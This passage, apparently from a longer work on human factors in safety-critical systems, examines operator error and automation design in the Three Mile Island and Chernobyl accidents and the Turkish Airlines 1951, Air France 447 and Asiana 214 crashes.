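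The Kemeny Commission thought the crew should have recognised the loss of coolant from the pressure and temperature alone, but it held their training partly responsible for turning a minor event into a dangerous one. Kunder's reaction supports the emphasis on training. He came in from outside, with no earlier decisions to defend, and found the readings as baffling as the crew did. The commission also found that a water leak into some valve controls had probably stopped the feedwater pumps at the start of the accident, and that the same leak had occurred at least twice before without the owner correcting it.

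### New procedures, displays and time limits

Plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so that operators respond to readings such as falling pressure and bring the plant to a safe condition without first working out which accident is under way. This makes understanding, the second of the four steps of an intervention, much less critical. At Three Mile Island, such a procedure could have required the crew to keep injecting water while the loop was close to boiling, whatever the pressuriser gauge showed.

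Operators still have to open a procedure for it to help them. Investigators for the NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) visited plants and interviewed crews after 17 events between 1990 and 1992. An operator at the LaSalle plant in Illinois said he normally handled emergencies from memory and checked the procedure afterwards, because it changed so often and he had to go through three pages to find the one step he needed.

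Control room designers concluded that a panel should show what equipment has done as well as what it has been told to do. For a relief valve, that means sensing its position or the flow through it. Plants also added a safety parameter display, which gathers the most important readings in one place. But in 1992, NRC investigators still found crews struggling because no instrument directly showed the flow through a relief valve.

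LaSalle was one such case, and it resembled Three Mile Island. In April 1992 a relief valve opened on the system that cleans the reactor's water, and automatic equipment was about to seal off the leak. An operator bypassed the equipment, with a supervisor's permission, to avoid spoiling a test. Weeks earlier, managers had criticised operators for letting a false signal trigger the same equipment. The crew sent people to check, confirmed the leak within minutes and let the equipment seal it off. Crews wrongly overrode a safety system in two of the 17 events, a higher failure rate than risk analysts were assuming for emergency cooling. The investigators had not picked the events at random, so two in 17 is not an estimate of how often operators do this.

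Another protection is a minimum time for operator action. Designers may not count on operators to act for a set number of minutes after an accident begins, so automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe on their own until then. If the set time is 30 minutes and a plant would need someone to open a valve after 20, the designers must automate the valve or slow the accident down, perhaps with a larger tank of water. Choosing the minimum time is difficult. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who examined the problem for the NRC, concluded that there had been too few real events to base the data on operating experience alone.

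A minimum time would not have prevented the damage at Three Mile Island. The injection pumps needed no operator action in the first few minutes, and the damage began when an operator intervened anyway. Preventing such interventions requires a rule that operators must leave a safety system running until the plant meets stated conditions. In 1992 some plants still had no such rule.

New, optional US rules for licensing nuclear plants came into force on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, describes a class of plant under these rules whose designers must show that it meets the safety criteria without relying on human action in an emergency.

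### The shift technical advisor

After the accident, the NRC also required plants to provide a *shift technical advisor* with engineering expertise to help the shift supervisor assess an emergency. The staffing changes in the NRC's *Task I.A* were meant to help crews better handle complex events. In a letter about the new requirements, the NRC called the advisor the preferable short-term method but left plants some room to propose alternatives.

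The case for an advisor is that people have more trouble noticing their own wrong plans than their own wrong actions. Someone who presses the wrong button can notice that the result differs from what they intended, but someone who correctly carries out a wrong plan gets no such signal. The NRC investigators cited the psychologist James Reason, who drew on simulated emergencies in which operators never noticed their own misdiagnoses and only people with "fresh eyes" did.

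Reason's real examples included Three Mile Island, where he credited the incoming shift supervisor with suspecting the relief valve. The Kemeny Commission was less sure. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the block valve by telephone shortly after 6:00. Frederick gave two accounts, one crediting the incoming supervisor and the other saying that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. Kunder, who had also come to the problem fresh, had been in the room since 4:45, more than an hour before the telephone call.

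The events of the early 1990s give better evidence that outsiders help, but the outsider was often not the advisor. At Catawba, an engineer who was in the control room on unrelated business helped the crew escape a wrong diagnosis. At Crystal River in 1991, pressure was falling because a spray valve had stuck open. The advisor helped look for the cause, but a manager suggested the valve closure that could stop the fall. Advisors did useful work elsewhere. At Diablo Canyon, one made the kind of cross-check the job was created for. The advisor saw a warning on the safety display that the reactor was losing its means of shedding heat, and told the supervisor it was probably false because other indications showed feedwater flowing.

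Many plants had weakened the advisor's role by giving it to someone who already had another job. The NRC encouraged this in 1986 by inviting plants to combine the advisor with a senior operator, though this partly conflicted with the aim of having someone look at problems with fresh eyes. When a relief valve stuck open at Dresden in 1990, the supervisor who doubled as advisor spent much of his time telephoning officials, and nobody challenged a mistaken order from the man who had taken over the control room. But a separate advisor who has not followed the shift may know too little about the state of the plant to help.

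Fort Calhoun had a dedicated advisor in July 1992, when a safety valve on its pressuriser stuck open. The crew quickly diagnosed the leak, and all the safety systems worked. But the crew had also practised a loss of coolant in the simulator, had better procedures than the Three Mile Island crew had in 1979, and had another person to handle emergency calls, so we can't tell from this event how much the advisor contributed. The investigators described their analysis as essentially expert opinion, and experiments on paired monitors can better isolate the effect of a second person.

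The final version of the study, the NRC's *Human Performance in Operating Events* (1993), still included the concern about advisors with conflicting duties. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, 20 of the 79 sites with dedicated advisors only kept them on call, and some plants had the advisor lead the fire brigade during an emergency. Researchers then studied staffing at seven plants and found that none had used a systematic method to decide how many people it needed. In 1996 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements, judging that it had too little evidence to justify a general rule.

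## Chernobyl, 1986: an accident often blamed on its operators

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a test at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button of the fourth reactor. The reactor's power surged, and within about seven seconds it exploded. Operators at Three Mile Island had ruined a reactor seven years earlier by turning down a working safety system, but at Chernobyl they probably destroyed one by switching on a safety system that did not work. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died in the following months, and the authorities evacuated some 135,000 people.

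That August, Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and the agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, largely accepted their account. The *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor.

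In 1991 a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg compared the crew's actions with the rules in force that night and found that several supposed violations had broken no rule. The advisory group then revised its judgement in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), which reprints the commission's findings.

### How the reactor could speed itself up

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design whose core was a stack of graphite blocks 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. Vertical tubes through the graphite held uranium fuel and cooling water. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split atoms, while the water carried away heat and absorbed some of the neutrons.

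Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When more water boiled, more neutrons were left to split atoms, so the power rose and boiled still more water. Engineers call this *positive void feedback*, where a void is a steam bubble. In the water-cooled reactors common in the West, the chain reaction also depends on the water to slow the neutrons, so it dies down if the water boils away.

A second effect opposed this one, because the chain reaction weakens as fuel gets hotter. This kept an RBMK stable near full power, but at low power the steam effect was stronger because a given rise in power produced a much larger volume of steam. The steam effect also grew as the fuel aged, because operators gradually removed the fixed neutron absorbers that came with a new core. The designers had neither calculated nor measured the effect below half power. According to Muellner (2019), in *Three Decades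 after Chernobyl*, they believed that a tube completely full of steam would weaken the reaction, when in fact it would greatly strengthen it.

Operators controlled the power with 211 rods, most of which they lowered into the core to absorb neutrons and raised to let the reaction speed up. The *operating reactivity margin* measured how much absorbing material the rods still had in the core, in equivalent standard rods, so two half-inserted rods counted roughly as one. The chief engineer had to approve running with a margin below 26 rods, and below 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down at once.

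The emergency shutdown depended on keeping a minimum number of rods in the core. This seems an odd safety limit, because fully raised rods have the most absorber left to insert. Operators thought the minimum was there to let them keep the power even across the core, which was also one of its purposes.

Most control rods had a 4.5-metre length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out that water, while the absorber was only starting to enter at the top.

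A rod that was already more than a metre down did not have this effect. With a margin of 30 rods, an emergency shutdown quickly weakened the reaction. With 15, it had only a small effect in the first six seconds. With seven, according to calculations made after the accident, it strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds.

### The night of the test

Engineers wanted the test to show whether a turbine spinning to a stop could power the cooling pumps if the plant lost its outside electricity, for the minute or so its diesel generators would need to start. In earlier trials the voltage had dropped too soon. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, wrote the programme for the new test. It called for the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts (MW) of heat, compared with 3,200 MW at full power.

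Operators had the reactor at half power before 4 a.m. on 25 April. At 2 p.m. they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required, but a grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity. They kept the reactor at half power until 11:10 p.m. with the emergency cooling still off. The shift that took over at midnight was not the crew originally assigned to the test, according to an extract from David Mosey's book *Reactor Accidents* in Nuclear Engineering International.

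At 12:28 a.m., while an operator was switching from one automatic power control system to another, the power fell from about 500 MW to 30 MW. After such a fall, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons. The crew raised more rods to compensate, and by 1:03 they had steadied the power at 200 MW. Dyatlov decided to run the test at that level. According to the IAEA, he did so because the crew could not get back to 700 MW, but Dyatlov later insisted that he had stopped at 200 MW because it was enough.

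The crew then started two extra coolant pumps, as planned. The additional water left less steam in the core, so they had to raise still more rods to maintain power. The water was now entering the core close to its boiling point, so a small increase in power would have produced a lot of steam.

At 1:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine, and four of the eight water pumps began to slow down with the turbine. Over the next 36 seconds, water flow fell by 10–15% while the power stayed steady. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that the power had passed 530 MW and was rising too fast. Fuel burst into the water, which flashed to steam, and the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and jammed the control rods partway down.

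Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The IAEA thought the falling water flow had probably let some extra steam form, and called the descending rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". The Kurchatov Institute, which had overseen the science behind the design, examined 13 explanations and found that all but the rod effect conflicted with the recorded data. The institute that had designed the reactor calculated in 1990 that the rods alone would not have caused enough damage, and proposed additional causes such as pump failure.

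The designers had an interest in that answer, but the calculation is also very sensitive to its assumptions. In another study, changing the assumed starting distribution of power by 20% raised the calculated power after six and a half seconds from 31 times its initial level to 64 times.

### What the crew could see and do

At 200 MW the reactor was running at about 6% of full power. The local automatic controllers, which used detectors inside the core, worked only above 10%. Below that, operators relied mainly on detectors outside the core, all at mid-height, which could not show how the power differed between the top and the bottom. That night the top and bottom halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. An operator in these conditions might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and the crew had little or no experience of them.

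No instrument on the control panel showed the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control console calculated it from some 4,000 inputs. This took 10 to 15 minutes according to the IAEA, or about five according to both Shteynberg's commission and Dyatlov. Either was too slow for a test that lasted less than a minute, but the crew had spent nearly an hour raising rods before the test, which was long enough for a calculation. They could also have estimated the margin by hand, by adding up the rod positions and correcting for the rods' unequal effects.

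In 1986 the IAEA wrote that the computer gave the operator a "clear warning" just before the test. The commission later found that the computer had only saved its readings to magnetic tape, at 1:22:30. Specialists at another plant used the tape after the accident to calculate the margin, which was eight rods.

The crew could disable some safety systems, bypass automatic shutdowns and suppress alarms by connecting jumper wires to terminals within easy reach. The operating procedures allowed this in some circumstances, but the crew had limited information about when they needed the protection.

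### The accusations and the revisions

The table compares the main accusations of 1986 with the advisory group's later findings.

| Accusation in 1986 | Did it break a rule? | Judgement in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 MW | No | There should have been a rule against it |
| Letting the power fall to 30 MW | Not established | Recent reports suggested no operator error as such |
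| Disconnecting the emergency core cooling | Not in principle, since the chief engineer had approved it | It did not affect the accident, but leaving it off for some 11 hours showed a poor attitude to safety |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown for the loss of both turbines | No, the procedures required this at low power | That shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
| Disabling protection against low water in the steam drums | Only in part: the crew failed to reset a threshold | A lower threshold stayed in force, and this did not affect the accident |
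| Running all eight coolant pumps | No, but the flow through some pumps exceeded the limit | Unsatisfactory, because the water entered the core close to boiling |
| Raising too many rods | Yes | More dangerous than anyone had acknowledged in 1986 |

Without the missing facts, the IAEA in 1986 called it a crucial violation to block the automatic reactor shutdown tied to the turbine, and thought that this shutdown would have saved the reactor at the start of the test. But it would have inserted the same control rods into the same core, only 36 seconds earlier.

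The table simplifies the revised findings on the fall to 30 MW. The commission wrote in one passage that the engineer at the controls had failed to correct an imbalance quickly enough, but in another it attributed the fall to an unknown cause.

The Soviet delegation in Vienna had not mentioned the defect in the rods, and the IAEA later wrote that its first account would have been different if it had known about it. Muellner notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other influential organisations had finished their analyses before the revision appeared, which helps explain why the first account is still common.

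### Whom did the crew trust too much?

The Chernobyl crew had no automatic protection that acted on the margin and no alarm to warn them that it was low. "Automation bias" therefore does not describe their failure to notice the low margin, because they had no automated signal about it to defer to. They might have assumed the reactor was safe because the other alarms were silent, which would resemble an omission error, but those alarms did not monitor the margin.

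The day before, staff had overruled the computer. At 7:10 a.m. on 25 April it calculated a margin of 13.2 rods, a level at which the rules required a shutdown, but the program had left out 12 partly inserted rods. Dyatlov argued that the true figure was at least 15. The commission thought that the staff had deliberately broken the rule, but found that this did not cause the accident. The episode may have led the operators to see the calculated margin as open to dispute.

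If anything, the designers had trusted operators too much. A reactor needs different protection against low water at different power levels, and the RBMK's designers had operators change the setting with a key. They had decided against an automatic switch because it could shut the reactor down when the water level fluctuated. Shteynberg's commission saw the same trust elsewhere in the design, including the decision to have operators watch the margin. Bainbridge's complaint that operators are left with whatever designers have not automated applies here, though these designers could have automated the change of setting and chose not to.

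The crew most clearly misplaced their trust in the shutdown system. They assumed, as operators of any reactor would, that pressing the button would stop the chain reaction. In late 1983, during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's own fourth reactor, physicists had discovered that the control rods could at first add power when inserted. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown might strengthen the reaction if the reactor had dropped to half power and had a reduced margin.

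The chief designer told the RBMK plants in 1984 that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150, but the operating instructions never included this limit. Even this limit would have allowed a margin of three to five rods, lower than on the night of the accident. Nobody corrected the rods themselves, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

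By the test for over-trust, the crew therefore trusted the button mostly because they lacked information. No gauge in the control room gave them a reason to doubt it, and the people who knew about the defect had not explained it to them.

The one clue had been that RBMK operators sometimes saw alarms for excessive power just after an emergency shutdown, as Dyatlov recalled in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995. They dismissed these alarms as false because they could not explain them, and the slower instruments that recorded the power showed nothing. V. P. Volkov, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, criticised the ministry that ran the plants for paying too little attention to such alarms. This is closer to over-trust, since people dismissed evidence against a safety system. But it happened over years and at several plants, and the ministry's engineers were much better placed to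 investigate than an operator on a night shift.

### Dyatlov's defence

Dyatlov was in the control room during the test. He received a severe dose of radiation, and the Soviet authorities imprisoned him from 1986 to 1990. He had strong reasons to blame the designers, and in a 1991 article for Nuclear Engineering International he called the design "the sole reason" for the accident. He said the control room had been quiet and an operator pressed the button on the foreman's order, because shutting down was part of the plan. This contradicts the 1986 account, in which the operator was reacting to a surge that had already begun. The recorded data support Dyatlov, since they show no increase in power before the operator pressed the button, but the commission could not establish why the operator did so.

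He admitted that the crew had failed to notice the margin falling below 15 rods. Eight rods were left, so the operators had "7 rods on their conscience", he wrote in 1995. He argued that those seven mattered little. By one published estimate, lowering the margin by 25 rods strengthened the steam effect by 0.5 percentage points, so seven rods would have added 7/25 × 0.5 = 0.14 points. The steam effect was already 2.5–3.0%, so the crew's contribution would have been about a twentieth of that.

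The sum leaves out a more important effect of the low margin. With too few rods in the core, the shutdown strengthened the reaction in its first seconds instead of slightly weakening it. Muellner concludes that the accident would not have happened if the crew had obeyed the rule on the margin. Dyatlov had already argued that 15 rods by no means guaranteed safety. He may have been right, because even with 15 rods the shutdown would have weakened the reaction only slightly in its first seconds.

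Following the rule could also have been dangerous. If the crew had learned at 1:22 that only eight rods remained, their instructions would have required them to shut down immediately by pressing the same button. The commission believed that from about 12:30 an emergency shutdown might already have been impossible without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. Nobody had told the crew that by then they needed to lower rods gradually and restore the margin before shutting down.

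### The case that remains against the crew

The IAEA still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". It criticized them most harshly for changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping to think, when they failed to reach the planned power. It also argued that a responsible crew would have known not to raise nearly all the control rods to the top, because even well-designed rods take too long to act from there.

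These criticisms hold up better than most made in 1986, because the crew could have seen the problem without knowing about the graphite. When a test cannot start from its planned conditions, someone should analyse the new conditions before going ahead. Dyatlov's best answer is that no rule forbade 200 MW, and that he had chosen 700 MW only because he expected to check some safety valves during the same shutdown. That explains why the change looked harmless to him. But he had written the programme and was the senior engineer in the room, and nobody outside the test was there to question his reasoning.

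Mosey considers the emphasis on operator error unfair, because the Soviet nuclear industry put electricity production first and the crew behaved as the industry had taught them. The commission also blamed a system of bonuses and penalties that favoured production over safety. Psychologists who had studied the plant's staff before and after the accident found them no better or worse than staff elsewhere. Muellner adds that a whole team overlooked the margin, and sees no evidence that another team would have acted differently. This suggests that replacing the crew would have done little to make the remaining RBMK reactors safer, though it doesn't make the decision to go ahead a good one.

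### Changes to the reactors

Most of the changes after the accident made the reactors less dependent on their operators. The IAEA listed these changes in 1992 from information supplied by the Soviet authorities, and did not claim to have verified them.

Engineers replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water at the bottom for the graphite to push out. They cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate set of 24 fast rods that could sharply weaken the reaction in under 2.5 seconds. To reduce the steam feedback, they put 80 to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core and used more highly enriched fuel to compensate. Plants raised the normal margin to between 43 and 48 rods and the shutdown limit from 15 to 30. The crew had supposedly broken a rule against steady operation below 700 MW in 1986, but that rule did not exist until after the accident.

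Control rooms also gained a numerical display of the margin. Such a display would have given the Chernobyl crew their best chance of noticing the danger early, if it had kept up with changing conditions and someone had explained why the number mattered.

Finally, the plants introduced a two-key system for bypassing emergency protection and prohibited any bypass while the reactor was producing power. Two keys make it harder for one person to disable protection on impulse, which had been easy with a jumper wire. They would probably not have prevented the accident at the fourth reactor. The bypasses that night were either permitted or had no effect on the outcome, and the chief engineer had approved the most conspicuous one in advance. The key system also did not cover the decision to continue at 200 MW.

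## Airliners: crews who did not notice, and crews who had seconds to take over

Airline pilots sometimes have less than a minute to act. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to find their mistake, and the Chernobyl operators spent nearly an hour raising control rods before their test. In 2009, two airliners with working engines crashed because their crews let them fly too slowly. Three pilots near Amsterdam did not notice that their aircraft was losing speed. The pilots of the other airliner, over the Atlantic, knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but lost control while trying to fly by hand.

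Both aircraft *stalled*. A wing produces enough lift only while the air follows its surface. As an aircraft slows, the wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle, called the *angle of attack*, to keep the same lift. Past a certain angle, the air breaks away from the wing and the aircraft drops, even if its nose points upward and its engines are at full power. To recover, pilots have to lower the nose, which is hard to do when the aircraft is already falling.

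### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

The trouble began with the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. At 2,000 feet it was reading −8 feet, and it did not detect the error. The autopilot steering the aircraft took its height from the right altimeter, which worked, but the autothrottle, which sets engine power to hold a chosen speed, took its height from the left.

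The autothrottle had a mode for the last moments of a landing, in which it closed the throttles and stopped holding any speed. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), this mode started when the measured height was below 27 feet, the flaps were far enough out, and the aircraft was not holding or moving to a set altitude. The false reading met the first condition, and the crew met the last when they began their descent from 2,000 feet. From then on, the autothrottle kept the throttles closed as if for landing, while the autopilot kept flying the aircraft down the approach path, raising the nose a little more as the speed fell.

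| Time | Height and speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft, 175 knots | The aircraft lined up with the runway, above the normal descent path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft, 168 knots | The crew started a steep descent, and the autothrottle cut the power to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft, 169 knots | The aircraft reached the descent path and began to slow down |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | The crew set the flaps for landing, then selected a speed of 144 knots |
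| 10:25:23 | 750 ft, 144 knots | The speed fell below the selected value |
| 10:25:38 | 126 knots | The frame around the speed reading turned amber and flashed |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft, 107 knots | The control columns shook to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | 350 ft | A pilot pushed the throttles fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled |

The crew therefore had 24 seconds between the moment the speed became too low and the stall warning. All three pilots were busy. The captain, in the left seat, was also the instructor. He was reading out the landing checklist and had probably just made the autopilot selections that the other pilot would normally have made. The first officer, in the right seat, was officially flying and was answering the checklist items. It was his seventeenth training flight with passengers and his first to Schiphol. One item took nine seconds because the faulty altimeter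 had also caused a green light and an amber warning light for the speed brakes to come on together. A safety pilot sat behind them to warn the captain of anything the others missed, but he was passing messages to and from the cabin crew.

Air traffic control had added to the crew's work by turning the aircraft toward the runway so late that it had to meet the descent path from above instead of from below, as is normal. The crew had to lose height and speed together, which required idle power. For roughly the first 75 seconds, the autothrottle's mistaken switch to idle therefore gave them the power setting they wanted.

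When the mode changed, "RETARD" replaced the usual speed control label at the top of both pilots' screens. But two autothrottle modes shared that label, and nothing on the screen distinguished them. One was an ordinary descent mode, after which the autothrottle went back to protecting the speed. To discover the fault, the crew had to notice that the throttles had not moved forward again when they should have, and people find it much harder to spot something that fails to happen than something that does.

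Each pilot's screen showed the speed. Older cockpits showed it with a needle on a round dial, so a pilot could see a deviation at a glance from the needle's position. The 737-800 showed it as a number on a moving strip, which takes longer to read. When the captain called "500 feet", he could have read the height on one side of his screen. The strip on the other side, at the same eye level, showed about 125 knots, 19 below the selected speed.

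### Did the crew trust the autothrottle too much?

The safety board concluded that the crew had failed to monitor the airspeed and had then recovered badly. It added that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because the airline's rules required them to have the flaps set and the checklist finished by then. Crews often break such rules. In the late 1990s, the Flight Safety Foundation found that many landings followed approaches that did not fully meet such criteria.

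The board had also asked Sidney Dekker, the critic of "complacency" as an explanation, to study the crew's behaviour. His *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) calls the accident an "automation surprise". The pilots had discussed the left altimeter and knew it was faulty. But they were using the right-hand autopilot and its computer, and their training suggested that this isolated them from the left altimeter. No pilot manual or course explained that the autothrottle always used the left one. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, so more experience would hardly have helped.

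This explains very well why the crew did not expect trouble, but less well why nobody looked at the speed in the last 24 seconds, because a pilot can see that 125 knots is below 144 without knowing how the autothrottle is wired. The safety board said the reason was not clear. By the test for over-trust, the pilots made an omission error, because the contrary information was within reach and they had some time to look at it. The error resembles those in experiments where people neglected an automated task because other tasks needed their attention more. Dekker objects that telling pilots to mistrust the machine and "stare harder at it" ignores that research and leaves in place a design in which one bad sensor can cut engine power.

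Boeing had relied on pilots to catch this fault. In 2004 it reviewed two flights on which false altimeter readings had closed the throttles early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, it decided that pilots had enough warning to intervene in time. Pilots usually did intervene in time. The aircraft that crashed had similar incidents on the two days before, and both crews switched off the automation and flew on safely. They filed no reports, because the fault did not recur on the way home and engineers could not reproduce it on the ground. The Dutch board thought that Boeing could reasonably have seen the danger and should have told pilots about it.

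Boeing and the US aviation regulator commented on the draft report before the board published it. The NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) reports a New York Times finding that these comments led the board to leave out most of Dekker's study. The published report still included research on why pilots overlook mode displays and the criticism of Boeing, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in facts.

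The crew also failed to take over properly once they had noticed. The first officer pushed the throttles forward almost as soon as the stall warning began. The captain took control at the same moment, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle, still switched on, pulled the throttles back to idle. Six more seconds passed before anyone pushed them fully forward. A correct and immediate recovery would have kept the aircraft flying. The first officer had practised recoveries recently, while qualifying on the 737, but the rules required no further practice after that, and the captain may not have practised one for many years.

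### Air France 447

Just after two in the morning on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, small tubes that measure airspeed by catching the oncoming air.

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 because the airspeed readings were inconsistent, and the automatic control of engine power then disconnected too. The flight computers normally block any command that would stall the aircraft, and pilots of this aircraft type were used to that protection. After rejecting the airspeed readings, the computers could no longer provide it.

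The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, covers the next four and a half minutes almost second by second. The co-pilot in the right seat said "I have the controls". The aircraft was rolling in light turbulence, and he corrected the roll with large sideways movements of the stick while also pulling it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that altitude, the engines have little power to spare, so an aircraft can climb this steeply only by losing speed.

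The other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds" after 11 seconds. He read out messages from the warning screen, saw that they were climbing, and asked his colleague several times to go down. The nose came down somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. About half a minute after the disconnection, the left-hand screen showed the correct speed again, 223 knots, which was about 50 lower than before.

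At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began repeating "stall". The pilot flying set full power and pulled the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. The warning went on for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

Then, just as the captain came back into the cockpit, the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Its computers treated the angle-of-attack reading as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the stall warning could not sound without a valid reading. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he needed to, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning started again, only to stop when he pulled back. According to the BEA, he reacted to the returning warning at least twice by pulling back. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and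 everyone on board died.

### Why the crew could not take over

The autopilot's disconnection alarm alerted both pilots, so they completed the first of the four steps, noticing. Within seconds they also knew that the airspeeds were wrong, but they failed at the second step. Neither connected the lost speeds with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which called for setting and holding a known nose position and engine power. The warning screen listed the consequences of the underlying fault one after another without naming the fault itself, and reading them out took time that the crew needed for flying.

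The BEA offers several reasons why the pilots might have disregarded the stall warning. An alarm for leaving the selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning. The stall warning had also come on briefly when the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it seem unreliable, and crews in earlier incidents had dismissed such warnings as false. The pilot flying may have believed an Airbus could not stall. He said "I have the impression we have speed" and reached for the speed brakes, so he may even have thought they were flying too fast.

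He may also have been following the *flight director*, which draws bars on the screen to show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the speeds became unreliable, then came back automatically. Four seconds before the long stall warning, they reappeared with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet a minute. A pilot who had seen the bars vanish when the data were bad could reasonably take their return to mean that the data were good. The BEA thinks he probably tried to follow them. If so, he made a commission error. The only evidence is that the aircraft's nose stayed fairly close to the position the bars indicated, but he never mentioned them.

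On this flight the pilot ignored one automatic signal that was right and probably followed another that was wrong. He needed to know which of the two to believe, and neither more nor less trust in automation overall would have saved him. A better design would have removed the bars until a pilot chose to bring them back.

Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or handling a loss of airspeed there. They had done their stall exercises in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where the aircraft has a much wider margin before it stalls, and they had known the warning was coming. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had made 16 landings in 368 hours of flight, and he would have spent most of those hours watching an autopilot.

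The crew also had little time. Impact was more than four minutes away, but recovery stopped being easy in less than one. The BEA judged that by 2:12 only a very determined crew with a good grasp of the situation might have regained control. The captain had not seen the fall begin, and he had to diagnose it while an alarm kept starting and stopping.

Airbus, the airline and the regulators had known for some time that ice could block the probes. They were replacing the probes with a better model, and Air France modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. They considered the remaining risk acceptable because a procedure for lost airspeed existed and earlier crews had come through safely. Hardly anyone had asked how many of those crews had used the procedure, and the BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply it.

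French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the AF447 crash. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found some acts of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible". Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court thought they could have prevented the crash by dealing earlier with known risks, including icing and inadequate training. Airbus announced a further appeal in a company statement, *AF447 Flight* (2026). The word "solely" concerns the companies' legal guilt and does not contradict the BEA's findings about the pilots' actions.

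The two accidents call for different remedies. The Dutch board asked Boeing and the regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning, which might well have saved the Turkish aircraft by drawing the three busy pilots' attention to their airspeed. On the Air France flight, an audible warning sounded for 54 seconds, but the pilots could not make sense of it. Practice flying by hand at altitude might have helped them, but it would have done little to make the Turkish crew check their speed.

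### Asiana 214 and the 737 MAX

A third crew let the speed fall because of a mode error, meaning that they misunderstood which mode the automation was in. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco airport, and three of its 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aircraft had been too high, and the captain flying it selected the wrong autopilot mode for the approach. Through further actions, he unknowingly left the autothrottle in a "hold" mode that no longer controlled the speed. The crew did not notice the speed falling, and did not begin to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The board's acting chairman said that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to AeroSpaceNews.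 In its findings, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, the board also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for making such an error more likely. The captain had flown the 777 for only 33 hours, but other airlines told a board member that their pilots did not understand the hold mode well either, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. An investigator replied that Boeing had used the same logic on its large airliners since the early 1980s. That is evidence that pilots usually fly safely with the hold mode, though few of them may understand it.

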